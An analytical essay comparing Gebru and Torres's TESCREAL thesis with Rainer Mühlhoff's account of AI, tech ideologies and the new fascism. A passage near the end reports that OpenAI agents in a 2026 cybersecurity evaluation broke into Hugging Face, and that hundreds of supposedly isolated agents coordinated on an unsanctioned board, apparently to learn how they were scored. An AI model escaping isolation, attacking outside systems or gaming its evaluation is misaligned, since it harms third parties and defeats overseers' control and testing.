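# Rainer Mühlhoff and the TESCREAL critique of Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres

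## The TESCREAL thesis of Gebru and Torres

TESCREAL is an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that these seven ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system able to do most intellectual tasks at or above human level. They trace the pursuit of AGI to eugenics, the programme of improving the human population's heritable traits. The German philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff took up the acronym in a 2025 book on AI and the new fascism. He has the same target but wants to explain an alliance between the tech industry and the far right, so evidence for their claim does not necessarily support his.

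Torres suggested the acronym as shorthand while drafting a paper with Gebru, who had proposed writing about eugenic thought in the AGI movement. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a live event, the two recalled that they could hardly introduce anyone without first listing a string of affiliations. The paper, "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence", appeared in the journal First Monday in April 2024. Its central claim, the bundle thesis, is that scholars should analyse the seven ideologies as one interconnected group. According to Jaiswal (2025) in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the thesis draws on writings by leading figures in the AGI movement, investigative reporting on projects and money, and historical scholarship on eugenics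 and transhumanism.

The paper belonged to a special issue on AI and power. The issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they had gathered work that had been hard to publish elsewhere, and that the contributors reviewed one another's papers in a deliberately supportive process. Earlier reviewers had complained that some of the papers generalised too much about people, a complaint Metcalf thought unfair.

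### The seven ideologies

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to remake their bodies and minds, living far longer and thinking far better, until their descendants count as "posthuman". In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), Torres calls it the backbone of the bundle and treats the next three letters as variations on it. Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement, was libertarian, and its members wanted intelligence, order and lifespan to grow without limit. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which follows the paper closely, dates it to 1988, when Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute. Singularitarians expect a "Singularity", when self-improving AI makes technological change too fast for humans to comprehend. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts it will happen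 in 2045. Modern cosmism, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out in 2010, envisages people merging with machines or uploading their minds, spreading through space and eventually re-engineering spacetime.

Rationalism here refers to the community that grew up around the website LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, not to the philosophy of Descartes. Its members train themselves to reason better with tools such as probability theory. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. It took shape in Oxford around 2011 and initially focused on global poverty. Longtermism, which grew out of EA, is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the overriding one.

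The strong form leans on arithmetic. Suppose humanity survives on Earth for another billion years, with a fresh eight billion people every century. A billion years holds ten million centuries, so the future contains

10⁷ × (8 × 10⁹) = 8 × 10¹⁶ people.

A project that lowers the chance of near-term extinction by one in a million then adds an expected 80 billion (8 × 10¹⁰) lives, ten times the number of people alive today. By this measure, the project is better than one that is certain to save every living person.

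Longtermists have worked with far larger populations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people in computer simulations. In a calculation that Torres cites, Bostrom assigns a 1% chance to a future of 10⁵² digital lives. He then considers reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential, by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point. Those inputs give 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ expected lives. Bostrom's stated answer is 10²⁰, which is too low for the inputs as Torres gives them, though either number far exceeds the present population. The argument also assumes that lives that may never begin count as much as lives under way, and that somebody can tell a minuscule reduction in risk from no reduction at all.

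### The argument and its evidence

Set out in steps, the argument from these ideologies to the AGI race and its harms has five premises.

1. The bundle descends from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Gebru and Torres divide the history into two waves. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, and his followers tried to change populations over generations, by getting people with favoured traits to have more children and stopping the "unfit" from having any. California began forced sterilisations in 1909 and continued until 1979, and Nazi Germany used its programme as a template. A later wave arose with genetic engineering, which made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. Transhumanism joins the two: Julian Huxley, whom the paper credits with naming it in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru said at the Truthdig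 event that she had expected a roundabout link between eugenics and AGI and found a direct one. Goertzel, co-editor of the first book on AGI, wanted "transhuman AGI".

The lineage is solid for transhumanism but thinner for rationalism and EA, because there it runs through shared members more than shared doctrine. Gebru remarked at the event that the movements behind the "REAL" letters do not have to be transhumanist, although longtermists seemed very much so to her. She saw a utilitarian habit of maximising some quantity in all seven movements. Torres replied that utilitarianism had been hugely influential in these circles but was not required for membership.

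2. The same people and communities turn up across the bundle. Bostrom is the showcase. He took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce in 1998, helped to found longtermism, and ran an Oxford institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Yudkowsky moved from the Extropians to the Singularity Institute, which he founded in 2000, and then to LessWrong. Torres likens the result to suburban sprawl, a cluster of towns with no clear borders. This is the easiest premise to check and probably the strongest, at least for founders and leaders. It tells a reader much less about someone who joined EA to give money to the global poor.

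3. The ideologies share a picture of the future, with a paradise and an apocalypse in it. In the paradise, superintelligent AI ends disease and scarcity, and posthumans settle the universe. In the apocalypse an AGI with the wrong goals destroys humanity, an outcome that Bostrom has called the default. Torres uses the shared picture to explain a quarrel. Yudkowsky has endorsed military strikes on data centres to delay AGI, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls developing AI a moral obligation. On Torres's reading they disagree about the probability of doom and hardly at all about the utopia on the other side of it. Gebru even wondered aloud whether the acronym should take in effective accelerationism, the newer movement for building AI as fast as possible. The observation is a good one, but it has a cost for the thesis. A worldview compatible both with bombing data centres and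 with building them at top speed cannot, on its own, explain why anyone builds them.

4. People in the bundle founded and financed the leading AGI companies. Globaia collects the paper's figures. DeepMind got early money from Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis secured Thiel's share after the Singularity Summit of 2010. Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015, and Open Philanthropy, a funder aligned with EA, later granted it $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, $500 million of it from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies. In conversation with Hendrix, Torres said that the profit motive is half of the picture or less, and that AGI would almost certainly not be a topic of discussion today if the ideologies had never existed. Torres could not remember whether the paper contains that last claim.

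The funding record is good evidence of how the race began. It explains less about the race's later course, because Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reached a reported $10 billion in 2023, and Torres grants that Microsoft and Google are motivated by profit. The record also doesn't show what would have happened without these donors, since others might have provided the money.

5. The movement carries eugenic prejudice into its systems and concentrates power. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, names racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism as attitudes that remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. The authors support this partly with the words of leading figures. Bostrom wrote to the Extropian mailing list that Black people are less intelligent than white people; by Torres's account he later apologised for a slur in the message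 but did not retract the claim. Several leading longtermists have cited Charles Murray, whose work the authors regard as scientific racism, with approval. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that EA leaders tested a scoring system that took points away from members with an IQ below 120.

Gebru and Torres cite the industry's conduct as evidence of harm. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters, according to a 2023 report in Time. LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images used to train image generators, went offline in December 2023 after child sexual abuse material was found in it. Gebru and Torres add that talk of extinction lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while escaping blame for such harm.

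The fifth premise is the weakest. The quotations matter because they show that some influential people held ugly views, but they cannot show how common those views are among the people who build the systems. Ordinary commercial pressure is a simpler possible explanation for the harms, since a firm with no interest in posthumans could also underpay its labellers and neglect its data to cut costs and ship early. To attribute the harms to eugenics in particular, one would want cases in which the ideology led a firm to decide differently than it would have for profit alone.

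### Systems without a defined use

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on the history of eugenics. Engineers test a product against a job and the conditions in which it has to do that job, but AGI has no such job. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", while Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin imagined a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. A test designed for one would be of little use for the other. If a system is supposed to perform any task in any circumstances, nobody can specify what it should and should not do, so nobody can design tests to establish its safety. In a phrase that Jaiswal quotes, Gebru and Torres call the systems that companies already sell as steps towards AGI "unscoped and thus unsafe".

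Gebru and Torres give the example of Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised for tasks including summarising academic papers and solving maths problems. Users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days. They argue that size makes matters worse. General systems need enormous datasets, and developers are less likely to document or understand data on that scale. Training also uses a great deal of energy, and the environmental harm falls hardest on marginalised groups.

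Gebru and Torres propose building "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. Burrell gave Hendrix the example of a tool that only diagnoses disease, which its makers have a much better chance of understanding and controlling. The paper also describes how the pursuit of generality can hurt such tools. The chief technology officer of Lesan AI, a start-up that makes machine translation for Ethiopian languages, reported that investors walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although the big models perform poorly in those languages.

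This argument counts strongly against any blanket assurance that a general system is safe. It counts less against particular uses, because a hospital can test a general model on one diagnostic task much as it would test a narrow tool. But the hospital's results are little evidence of how the model will behave for other users, and a company that sells one system for everything is answerable for how it behaves for them too. A reader can accept all of this without accepting the genealogy, or accept the genealogy without accepting this.

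### What the authors do not claim, and where Torres stands

Gebru and Torres write that the ideologies drive the AGI race "even though not everyone associated with the goal of ..." to them, and they accept that people working on AGI may not realize how close they are to these views. Someone linked to one ideology need not subscribe to the other six, or even share all the beliefs of its leading figures. However, Torres writes in the Truthdig essay that the most influential figures often champion the most radical views.

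Torres defines "TESCREAList" in two ways in the same essay. Near the start, the word applies to someone who endorses most or all of the bundle; later, it applies to anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". The second definition covers a person who donates through EA and reads LessWrong, even if they think that mind uploading is silly and that nobody should build AGI. Much of the dispute over the acronym depends on which definition a writer has in mind, and Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all.

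Torres writes as a former insider. Torres told Sirius, in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, that the two sides met in the mid-2000s, when Torres was hostile to transhumanism and wrote a second published paper criticizing it. Torres then spent about ten years inside the movement, many of them working on AI safety and existential risk, and belonged to the longtermist community before the word "longtermism" was coined in 2017. At the event with Gebru, Torres said that when the two started on the paper, it was surprising and upsetting to find how often racist, ableist and sexist attitudes surfaced in that community. By 2023 Torres was calling the movement "a destructive and dangerous force in the world". Torres knows the movement's texts closely from those years inside, though this does not settle whether Torres now reads them fairly. Gebru says she reads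 them only when she absolutely has to.

Torres states the thesis more strongly in *TESCREAL*, a reference entry published after the First Monday paper. The entry describes a single movement with a techno-utopian philosophy at its core and roots in nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as well as eugenics. In its summary, Torres explains the AGI race as a "cosmic mission of realizing utopia" and does not mention the role of profit, which Torres had acknowledged when speaking to Hendrix. According to Torres, other critics of AI study consequences such as worker exploitation, disinformation and environmental damage, while the TESCREAL framework addresses the root causes.

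## The claims Mühlhoff shares with Gebru and Torres

Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher and mathematician, is professor of ethics and critical theories of AI at Osnabrück University in Germany. Critical theory, in the broad sense, is philosophy that studies how power shapes institutions, knowledge and people, in order to change them. Reclam published his short book *Künstliche Intelligenz und der neue Faschismus* ("Artificial Intelligence and the New Fascism") on 16 July 2025, and it sold unusually well for philosophy. By 10 November 2026 it had spent fifty weeks on the Spiegel bestseller list, according to Mühlhoff's *New Book “AI and the New Fascism” (Reclam Verlag)*. The expanded German edition of 12 June 2026 has 211 pages, up from 160, and a French translation followed in September. Pluto Press scheduled the English translation, *AI and the New Fascism*, for 20 November 2026.

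Two Austrian reviewers, Walli (2025) and Mokre, trace the acronym TESCREAL to Gebru and Torres in reviews that share the book's title, *Künstliche Intelligenz und der neue Faschismus*. Walli locates Mühlhoff's overview of the TESCREAL ideologies on pages 73 to 90 of the first edition. Mokre counts the overview among the book's greatest strengths, but says that Mühlhoff does not discuss cosmism, which applies only to the first edition.

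Mühlhoff, Gebru and Torres agree that the ideologies converge on AGI, that they continue eugenic and elitist thinking, and that speculation about AI's future hides the harm AI does now. Cosmism matters more to Gebru and Torres's argument than to Mühlhoff's, because it gives them, through Ben Goertzel, one of their most direct links between transhumanism and the AGI industry. Mühlhoff is more interested in the ideologies' political consequences. According to Mokre's summary of his overview, rationalism quickly became a point of reference for neoreactionaries, and effective altruism went from advising donors to remodelling civil society on technocratic, free-market lines.

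### AGI as the meeting point

Walli and Mokre both report that Mühlhoff places AGI at the centre of the bundle. According to Mokre, rationalists focus on AGI's dangers, transhumanists on its possibilities and longtermists on its supposed inevitability.

The last of these claims needs qualifying. Longtermists may think somebody will build AGI sooner or later, but they can't think the outcome is fixed. Bostrom's arithmetic, for example, makes no sense unless people can change the risk of extinction. AGI also isn't equally central to all seven movements, since a donor can follow the methods of effective altruism without holding any view about it. The claim fits the leading figures and the AI-focused wings of these movements much better than it fits their membership.

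Gebru and Torres rely heavily on evidence about who founded and financed the AGI companies. Mühlhoff adds an account of why people find the idea of AGI believable, which he gives at length in his academic book *The Ethics of AI* (2025). There he uses "genius AI" for the picture of intelligence as something that sits inside a machine and shows itself when the machine interacts with us. He traces this picture to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. The judge sees only text and has to infer what lies behind it.

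People make the inference easily. In the mid-1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him build it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

Mühlhoff's alternative is "human-aided AI". He defines today's AI as a project to capture cognitive skills by using people as parts of a computation, mostly without their noticing. For instance, when Facebook users tagged their friends in photographs, they also supplied labels for face recognition. Low-paid workers label data and moderate content, and people who wrote books and websites provided the text that trains chatbots. On this view, AI is a network that needs human contributions at every stage, so it is wrong to describe it as a superintelligent machine that outgrows humanity.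 Mühlhoff thinks the "genius" picture often underpins fantasies of an AI takeover.

Mühlhoff objects that the idea of AGI puts the intelligence in the wrong place, while Gebru and Torres object that AGI has no definition an engineer could test. His account of where AI systems get their abilities is largely right, and it explains why he regards the industry's wealth as taken from the public. But the origin of these abilities doesn't limit what the systems can do. A chess player can learn everything from other people's games and then beat all of those people. Likewise, a model that learned its skill from millions of human authors could still surpass each of them.

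### Eugenic and elitist inheritance

Mühlhoff made the eugenics charge before the book appeared, in a February 2025 article about Elon Musk's takeover of US federal agencies. In the English version, *The New Fascism Is Here*, he writes that Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Musk have for decades spread an ideology disguised in "pseudo-philosophical theories like longtermism, effective altruism, and transhumanism". He says it is now revealing itself as a political force of racism, social Darwinism and "21st-century eugenics". According to *Philosopher*, heise online's report on one of his talks, he traces the ideology of AI elites to transhumanism and longtermism. In his view they treat technological progress as an evolutionary force that should raise humans above themselves, and he sees eugenic, elitist and anti-democratic tendencies in this.

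The dates contradict the sentence about "decades." Transhumanism is old enough, but when Mühlhoff wrote, effective altruism had existed for about fourteen years and the word "longtermism" for about eight. Andreessen is also an awkward example of either, because he has no patience with people who want to slow AI down to reduce existential risk. Mühlhoff was writing a polemic during a political crisis, and the article mentions these theories only in passing. Even so, he attributes to three investors doctrines that they hold to very different degrees, if at all.

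The book has a better argument, which doesn't depend on whether longtermism descends from eugenics. Mokre outlines it while explaining longtermism. If future lives count as much as present ones, and settling the galaxy would produce vastly more of them, then the interests of the eight billion people alive today are negligible in the total, and almost any injustice today is excusable as long as it speeds up that growth.

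The conclusion also assumes that there are no limits on what one may do to people for the sake of a better total, and that the injustice in question would really improve the long-term future. Someone who gives future lives great weight can reject both assumptions. They could hold that rights come first, or that a society that mistreats its members is unlikely to produce a good long-term future. Mühlhoff's argument is a warning about how powerful people could use longtermism. Showing that they do use it this way would require evidence of actual decisions.

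It also helps to distinguish eugenics from elitism, which Mühlhoff tends not to do. Elitism is the belief that some people are fit to decide for everyone else, and a person can hold it without caring about genes. The charge of elitism is easier to support, since a few founders and investors openly propose to decide the future of the species. The eugenics charge is convincing for parts of transhumanism, where Gebru and Torres documented the connection. Mühlhoff mostly relies on the same history, so his agreement with them is not independent evidence.

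### The distraction claim

Gebru and Torres object that talk of extinction diverts attention from the companies. Mühlhoff argues that hope distracts people as much as fear does. apabiz (2026), the publication of a Berlin anti-fascist archive, quotes him describing the public debate as a "schrilles Wechselspiel" (shrill interplay) of apocalyptic visions and fantasies of salvation. In announcing his book, Reclam asks why speculation about salvation or annihilation distracts the public from real harm. *#rp26 speaker Rainer Mühlhoff*, published by the Berlin conference re:publica, introduces his 2026 talk with much the same question.

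The harm he has in mind comes largely from prediction. For example, a company can train a model on data from people who disclosed both their health problems and their online behaviour, then use it to estimate the health of a job applicant who disclosed only their online behaviour. The applicant never consented to this and may never find out. The training data can be anonymous, so, as Mühlhoff reads it, European data protection law does not cover much of the process.

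Such predictions can also bring about what they predict. An applicant turned away because of a supposed risk of drug abuse loses a job, which makes drug abuse more likely. When a public authority works this way, a person's entitlement to a benefit depends on how similar people behaved in the past. Mokre reports that, in Mühlhoff's terms, the decision on an individual case becomes a bet on that case. Mühlhoff also draws on Gebru's own earlier research. In 2018, she and Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial face-analysis systems failed dark-skinned women in particular, a flaw that separate tests for gender and skin colour could easily miss.

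There are two distraction claims. The first is that attention is limited, so attention given to extinction is not available for hiring software. The second concerns how people imagine AI. Mühlhoff argues that most AI runs in data centres and that we never encounter it as a robot or a conversation partner. If people imagine AI as an agent with a will of its own, they may not recognise its role in a credit score or a rejected job application. He makes the same complaint about academic ethics, writing that the study of machines as moral agents "distracts from the pressing impacts AI already exerts in the present".

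Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of AI catastrophe reduces concern about AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but they didn't reduce concern about immediate harms. Respondents were also much more worried about immediate harms than existential ones.

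This is good evidence against the version of the claim that Reclam advertises, which is about the public. The sample is large, and the researchers tested the hypothesis directly. Reading a few headlines is admittedly different from following years of coverage. But a strong effect should still have left some trace, and the respondents' priorities were close to the ones Mühlhoff recommends.

The experiments don't measure what happens in parliaments and foundations. A person can worry about two things at once, but a committee with time for one hearing has to choose, and so does a funder with a fixed budget. A legislator could be sincerely concerned about welfare algorithms and still spend the whole session on a bill about superintelligence. To find out whether one subject takes time and money from the other, one would have to count hearings, bills and grants on each over time, and then estimate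 what lawmakers and funders would have done otherwise. That estimate is particularly hard to make for money. A grant for research on extinction takes money from research on discrimination only if the donor would have funded that instead, and the donor might have given nothing to AI research at all.

Hoes and Gilardi also did not test the version about pictures. A suitable experiment would show some people stories about rogue robots and then ask whether they recognise an automated benefits decision as a use of AI. This version seems more plausible than the other because it requires only that a vivid image keeps people from noticing a dull one. But it is still a hypothesis, and Mühlhoff writes as if it were established.

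### A third boom and the prospect of winter

Pluto's description of the English edition, reproduced in Wordery's *AI and the New Fascism*, calls AGI and longtermism "speculative phantasms". The book supports this with the history of AI, which Mokre summarises as three "summers", periods when researchers and investors put great effort and money into the field. The first came in the 1960s, the time of ELIZA. In the second, in the 1980s, programmers translated expert opinion into long chains of if-then rules. The third began in the 2010s and produced today's chatbots. Mühlhoff sees no reason why the third summer should not also end in a "winter", the slump in funding and interest that follows disappointment, and he fears that the industry will remake society along authoritarian lines first.

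Two earlier slumps are weak evidence that another will come, and events in 2026 have weakened the doubt about AI's capabilities behind that prediction. In October 2026 Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. 3-SAT is a logic puzzle with n variables, each true or false. The puzzle gives a list of conditions, each satisfied by any one of three options, and asks whether some setting of the variables satisfies them all. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many results in computer science relied, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ time in the worst case, for some fixed number c above zero. The new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough puzzles it falls below cn however small c is, which makes the hypothesis false. Anthropic reports that an internal version of its model Claude found the core of the algorithm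 with no human input. OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). That refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

This is hard to reconcile with the view in *The Ethics of AI* that AI today is "much less about imitating, replacing or surpassing" human intelligence. The model learned from human mathematicians, as one would expect from Mühlhoff's theory of human-aided AI, and then did something that none of them had managed. One such result doesn't make the model an AGI, and nobody can say exactly what would, because there is no agreed definition. But "phantasm" is no longer a good word for the goal. An AI winter is still possible, because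 investors can lose patience with a technology that works and stop funding it, but the algorithm would still exist.

The second case is more awkward for Mühlhoff, because it concerns machines acting on their own. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

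Mühlhoff had put AI takeover and alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human intentions and values, among the topics that project trouble into an imagined future. In *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* (2025), he calls for an ethics that moves beyond debates of alignment. The break-in was an alignment failure that harmed a real company. What the agents would do was a practical question, whether or not they were conscious or morally responsible, and it did not distract from the harm AI does now because the break-in was part of that harm.

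Mühlhoff's critique of power holds up better because it never depended on AI being weak. He calls the debate over whether machines really think politically irrelevant, and would rather ask who gains when people hand decisions to machines. That question becomes more pressing as the machines improve. The Claude model that found the 3-SAT algorithm was internal, so a single company decided who could use it and for what. OpenAI ran the evaluation and an outside firm suffered the break-in, which is a fair example of a company imposing risks on people who had no say.

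One of Mühlhoff's practical proposals is also still sound. According to heise online, he and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier want the law to tie a trained model to the purpose its makers created it for, and to require a register where others can check that purpose. A model built for medical research could then not be used for hiring. This is close to the "well-scoped systems" of Gebru and Torres and has the same difficulty, since a company that sells a general model has no single purpose to register. Regulators could make the company register each use separately, or they could refuse general models altogether, which would mean giving up much more in 2026 than when Mühlhoff first published his book.

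## Fascism and power in Mühlhoff's version

Mühlhoff asks why so many of the people who finance and run the tech industry have sided with Donald Trump, whereas Gebru and Torres ask why companies are racing to build AGI. His main thesis, which Walli quotes from the opening pages of the first edition, is that the fascist potential of far-right politics grows out of its synergy with elitist tech ideologies, with AI as the pivot between them.

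"Synergy" implies that each side has something the other lacks. As Mokre reads the book, the far right has a mass following and the investors have capital. He adds his own reason why tech capital matters so much. The fossil-fuel and property companies behind Trump's first presidency were also rich, but they seem to him less powerful than the tech companies and less able to influence their customers and staff.

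### Three marks and a disposition

Mühlhoff writes on page 13 that his book does not aim to define fascism. About a hundred pages later he gives what both Austrian reviewers treat as a definition. It has three marks:

1. rejection of democracy and equality
2. readiness to use violence
3. use of technology as an instrument of power

Mokre explains that, for the first mark, Mühlhoff contrasts fascism with a conception of democracy in which people debate their political ideas and take turns in power. He uses "violence" to mean violence outside the state's monopoly on force. His historical example for the third mark is the Nazi regime's use of IBM punch-card machines, and his present-day example is AI-supported surveillance in the United States. Walli thinks the emphasis on technology is the best thing about the approach because earlier theories of fascism neglected technology.

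In the last chapter Mühlhoff goes further and describes fascism as a disposition of character and the way it works politically, no longer as a particular political system. After interviewing him, Glösel (2026) similarly describes the new fascism in *Tech-Konzerne liefern autoritären Staaten die KI zur Überwachung ihrer Bürger* as more a process than a mere ideology. Under either description, an observer can diagnose fascism in a country that still holds elections.

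### From the ideologies to the benefits office

Mühlhoff's argument has three links. The first connects the TESCREAL ideologies to the Dark Enlightenment, or neoreaction, the anti-democratic, anti-egalitarian current of the philosopher Nick Land and the blogger Curtis Yarvin. Yarvin wants a "CEO monarchy", a state rebuilt as a company under a dictator. As Mokre describes the plan, small autocratic states, or "government corporations", would have shareholders, who could vote because of their wealth and power, and customers, who would have no rights.

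Both sets of ideas include an interest in eugenics and the belief that a future technological paradise justifies extreme inequality until it arrives. But this overlap is weak evidence of influence. If neoreactionaries read rationalist websites, that is evidence about neoreactionaries rather than rationalists. The two sets of ideas also differ greatly. The Extropians wanted as little government as possible, while Yarvin wants a ruler whom nobody can vote out. In *Warum Rainer Mühlhoffs KI-Faschismus-These nicht überzeugt*, an essay for the German edition of Jacobin, Kremers (2026) objects that anyone who lumps internet libertarians together with neoreactionaries cannot explain why the tech elite is moving to the right.

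Peter Thiel shows how a person might move from libertarianism to authoritarianism. In 2009 he wrote, as a libertarian, that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. Someone who thinks voters are the main threat to freedom may come to prefer a competent autocrat. But Thiel changed his mind about democracy while plenty of other libertarians did not, and membership in the TESCREAL bundle cannot explain that difference.

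The second link is people. Walli reports that Yarvin is well connected in California and Washington, and that his admirers include Thiel and Vice President JD Vance. Elon Musk had a direct role in government through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). On 20 February 2025, Argentine president Javier Milei gave Musk a gold-plated chainsaw at a conservative conference, and Musk called it "the chainsaw for bureaucracy". According to Kremers, Mühlhoff treats the scene as a symbol of the new alliance.

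This is the best documented part of the argument, but the evidence links the government more firmly to tech billionaires than to the Dark Enlightenment. In 2012 Yarvin proposed that a new government should "retire all government employees", and the mass dismissals under DOGE look like a first step towards that. But American conservatives wanted a smaller civil service long before Yarvin wrote anything, and Musk had cut staff just as ruthlessly at Twitter. The government officially dissolved DOGE in early July 2026, as Kremers notes, so much now depends on what it left behind in the agencies.

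The third link is AI inside the state. *#rp26 speaker Rainer Mühlhoff*, the announcement of his talk at re:publica, quotes him as saying that DOGE took over the administration with "a combination of surprise, intimidation and hacker tactics". He regards AI as essentially a technology for gathering, securing and exercising power. In *Bei SRF Sternstunde Philosophie*, his announcement of a Swiss television interview, Mühlhoff (2026) uses the word "Menschensortiertechnologie", a technology for sorting people.

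Unemployment benefit illustrates what Mühlhoff fears and what he means by a bet on a case. Under the rule of law, an official who wants to stop a woman's payments has to establish something about her, for instance that she turned down a suitable job. She can appeal and show that it isn't true. But the office might instead use a model trained on the records of past claimants. The model gives her a high risk score because many people with similar records turned out not to qualify, and the office stops her payments. The score may be accurate about people like her, but she can't refute the decision by correcting a fact about her conduct, because the office never alleged one.

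An invented example shows why an office might like the bet. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 claimants are not entitled to their benefit. A model flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else, and the office stops every flagged payment. It stops 1,600 payments correctly and 4,900 wrongly, so about three quarters of the people who lose their benefit were entitled to it. Unless enough people appeal, the office still saves 6,500 payments, about four times as many as if it had stopped only the correct ones.

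Mühlhoff says that the person affected turns from a citizen into a customer. Unlike a citizen, a customer has no legal claim on the state or share in governing it, and can only take what the provider offers. He sees a connection here with Yarvin, who would organise the whole state to treat people as the scoring model already treats the claimant.

Democracies have made such bets without neoreactionary influence. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to select childcare-benefit claims for checks, and wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for repayment. An office under pressure to find fraud and save money can do this whatever its ministers think of democracy, so the third link doesn't depend on the first two. But the Dutch case also supports Mühlhoff's concern about who governs. Journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal, and the government resigned over it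 in January 2021. In a state run on Yarvin's plan, customers could have complained only to the management.

### Power in *The Ethics of AI*

Mühlhoff sets out the theory behind this account in *The Ethics of AI*, which is free to read online. His method is "critique first, normativity second". Before judging a technology, he asks what social conditions allow it to exist and how people came to accept it as normal. He draws on Marx, Nietzsche and Spinoza, and above all on Michel Foucault and Judith Butler.

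Mühlhoff takes from Foucault and Butler the idea that power not only forbids things but also shapes what people want and how they see themselves, a process philosophers call the making of subjects. For example, people share photographs and follow an app's suggestions without being forced, because they enjoy it and find it useful. The design of digital services makes this behaviour feel natural, and the behaviour produces data. Mühlhoff concludes that users' willingness is part of how the power works, so their consent gives society little protection against it.

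The data give companies what Mühlhoff calls prediction power, the ability to estimate facts about almost anyone, automatically and on a huge scale. An operator sorts people into "buckets" and treats each bucket differently. Many buckets have no name, since a model may combine hundreds of traces of behaviour, and people may never learn that they belong to one. Mühlhoff draws on cybernetics, the science of control through feedback, to explain how such predictions come true. The effects of unequal treatment appear in new data, which then seem to confirm the original sorting.

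He describes the result as a world of "large numbers and few reasons". Companies tolerate mistakes about some people as long as the system is profitable on average, much as the benefits office tolerates its 4,900 wrong decisions. This makes him suspicious of efforts to remove bias from AI. He warns that researchers who report errors can end up as a free bug-reporting service for systems that exist to treat people unequally. He is right that somebody should first ask whether the office ought to bet at all, but reducing errors matters too. If the model in the example flagged 1% of entitled claimants instead of 5%, 3,920 more people would keep their money.

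Because the harm comes from millions of small contributions, Mühlhoff treats responsibility for it as collective instead of looking for a single culprit. He takes this idea from the political philosophers Hannah Arendt and Iris Marion Young. Collective responsibility is more about what people should do together from now on than about who is to blame for the past. Mühlhoff compares the problem to climate change. He wants public debate and political pressure for stronger regulation, and says that deleting Google from one's phone is not necessarily the point.

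Mühlhoff's academic book fits awkwardly with his book on fascism in two ways. First, in *The Ethics of AI*, the desire for efficiency and profit is enough to produce most of the harm, whereas Gebru and Torres trace the same harms to eugenics. Mühlhoff does, however, wonder how much racist intention is hidden in the idea of governing populations by algorithm. Second, he calls it far-fetched to centre AI ethics on the moral behaviour of individuals, yet his later definition of fascism is about individual character. The two can be reconciled because he believes that technology helps to form character, but he would then need to show how particular platforms produce the fascist disposition. In *Volksbühne Berlin, Red Salon*, the notice for a book launch, he points to the anti-feminist forums of the "manosphere", which offer at least a starting point.

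Mühlhoff says he is writing for sympathetic readers and is not trying to win over sceptics. That is a legitimate way to build a political movement, but it leaves sceptics to do much of the checking themselves.

### Four differences from Gebru and Torres

| | Gebru and Torres | Mühlhoff |
|---|---|---|
| Main explanation | Ideologies descended from eugenics drive the race to AGI | Tech ideologies and far-right politics strengthen each other through AI |
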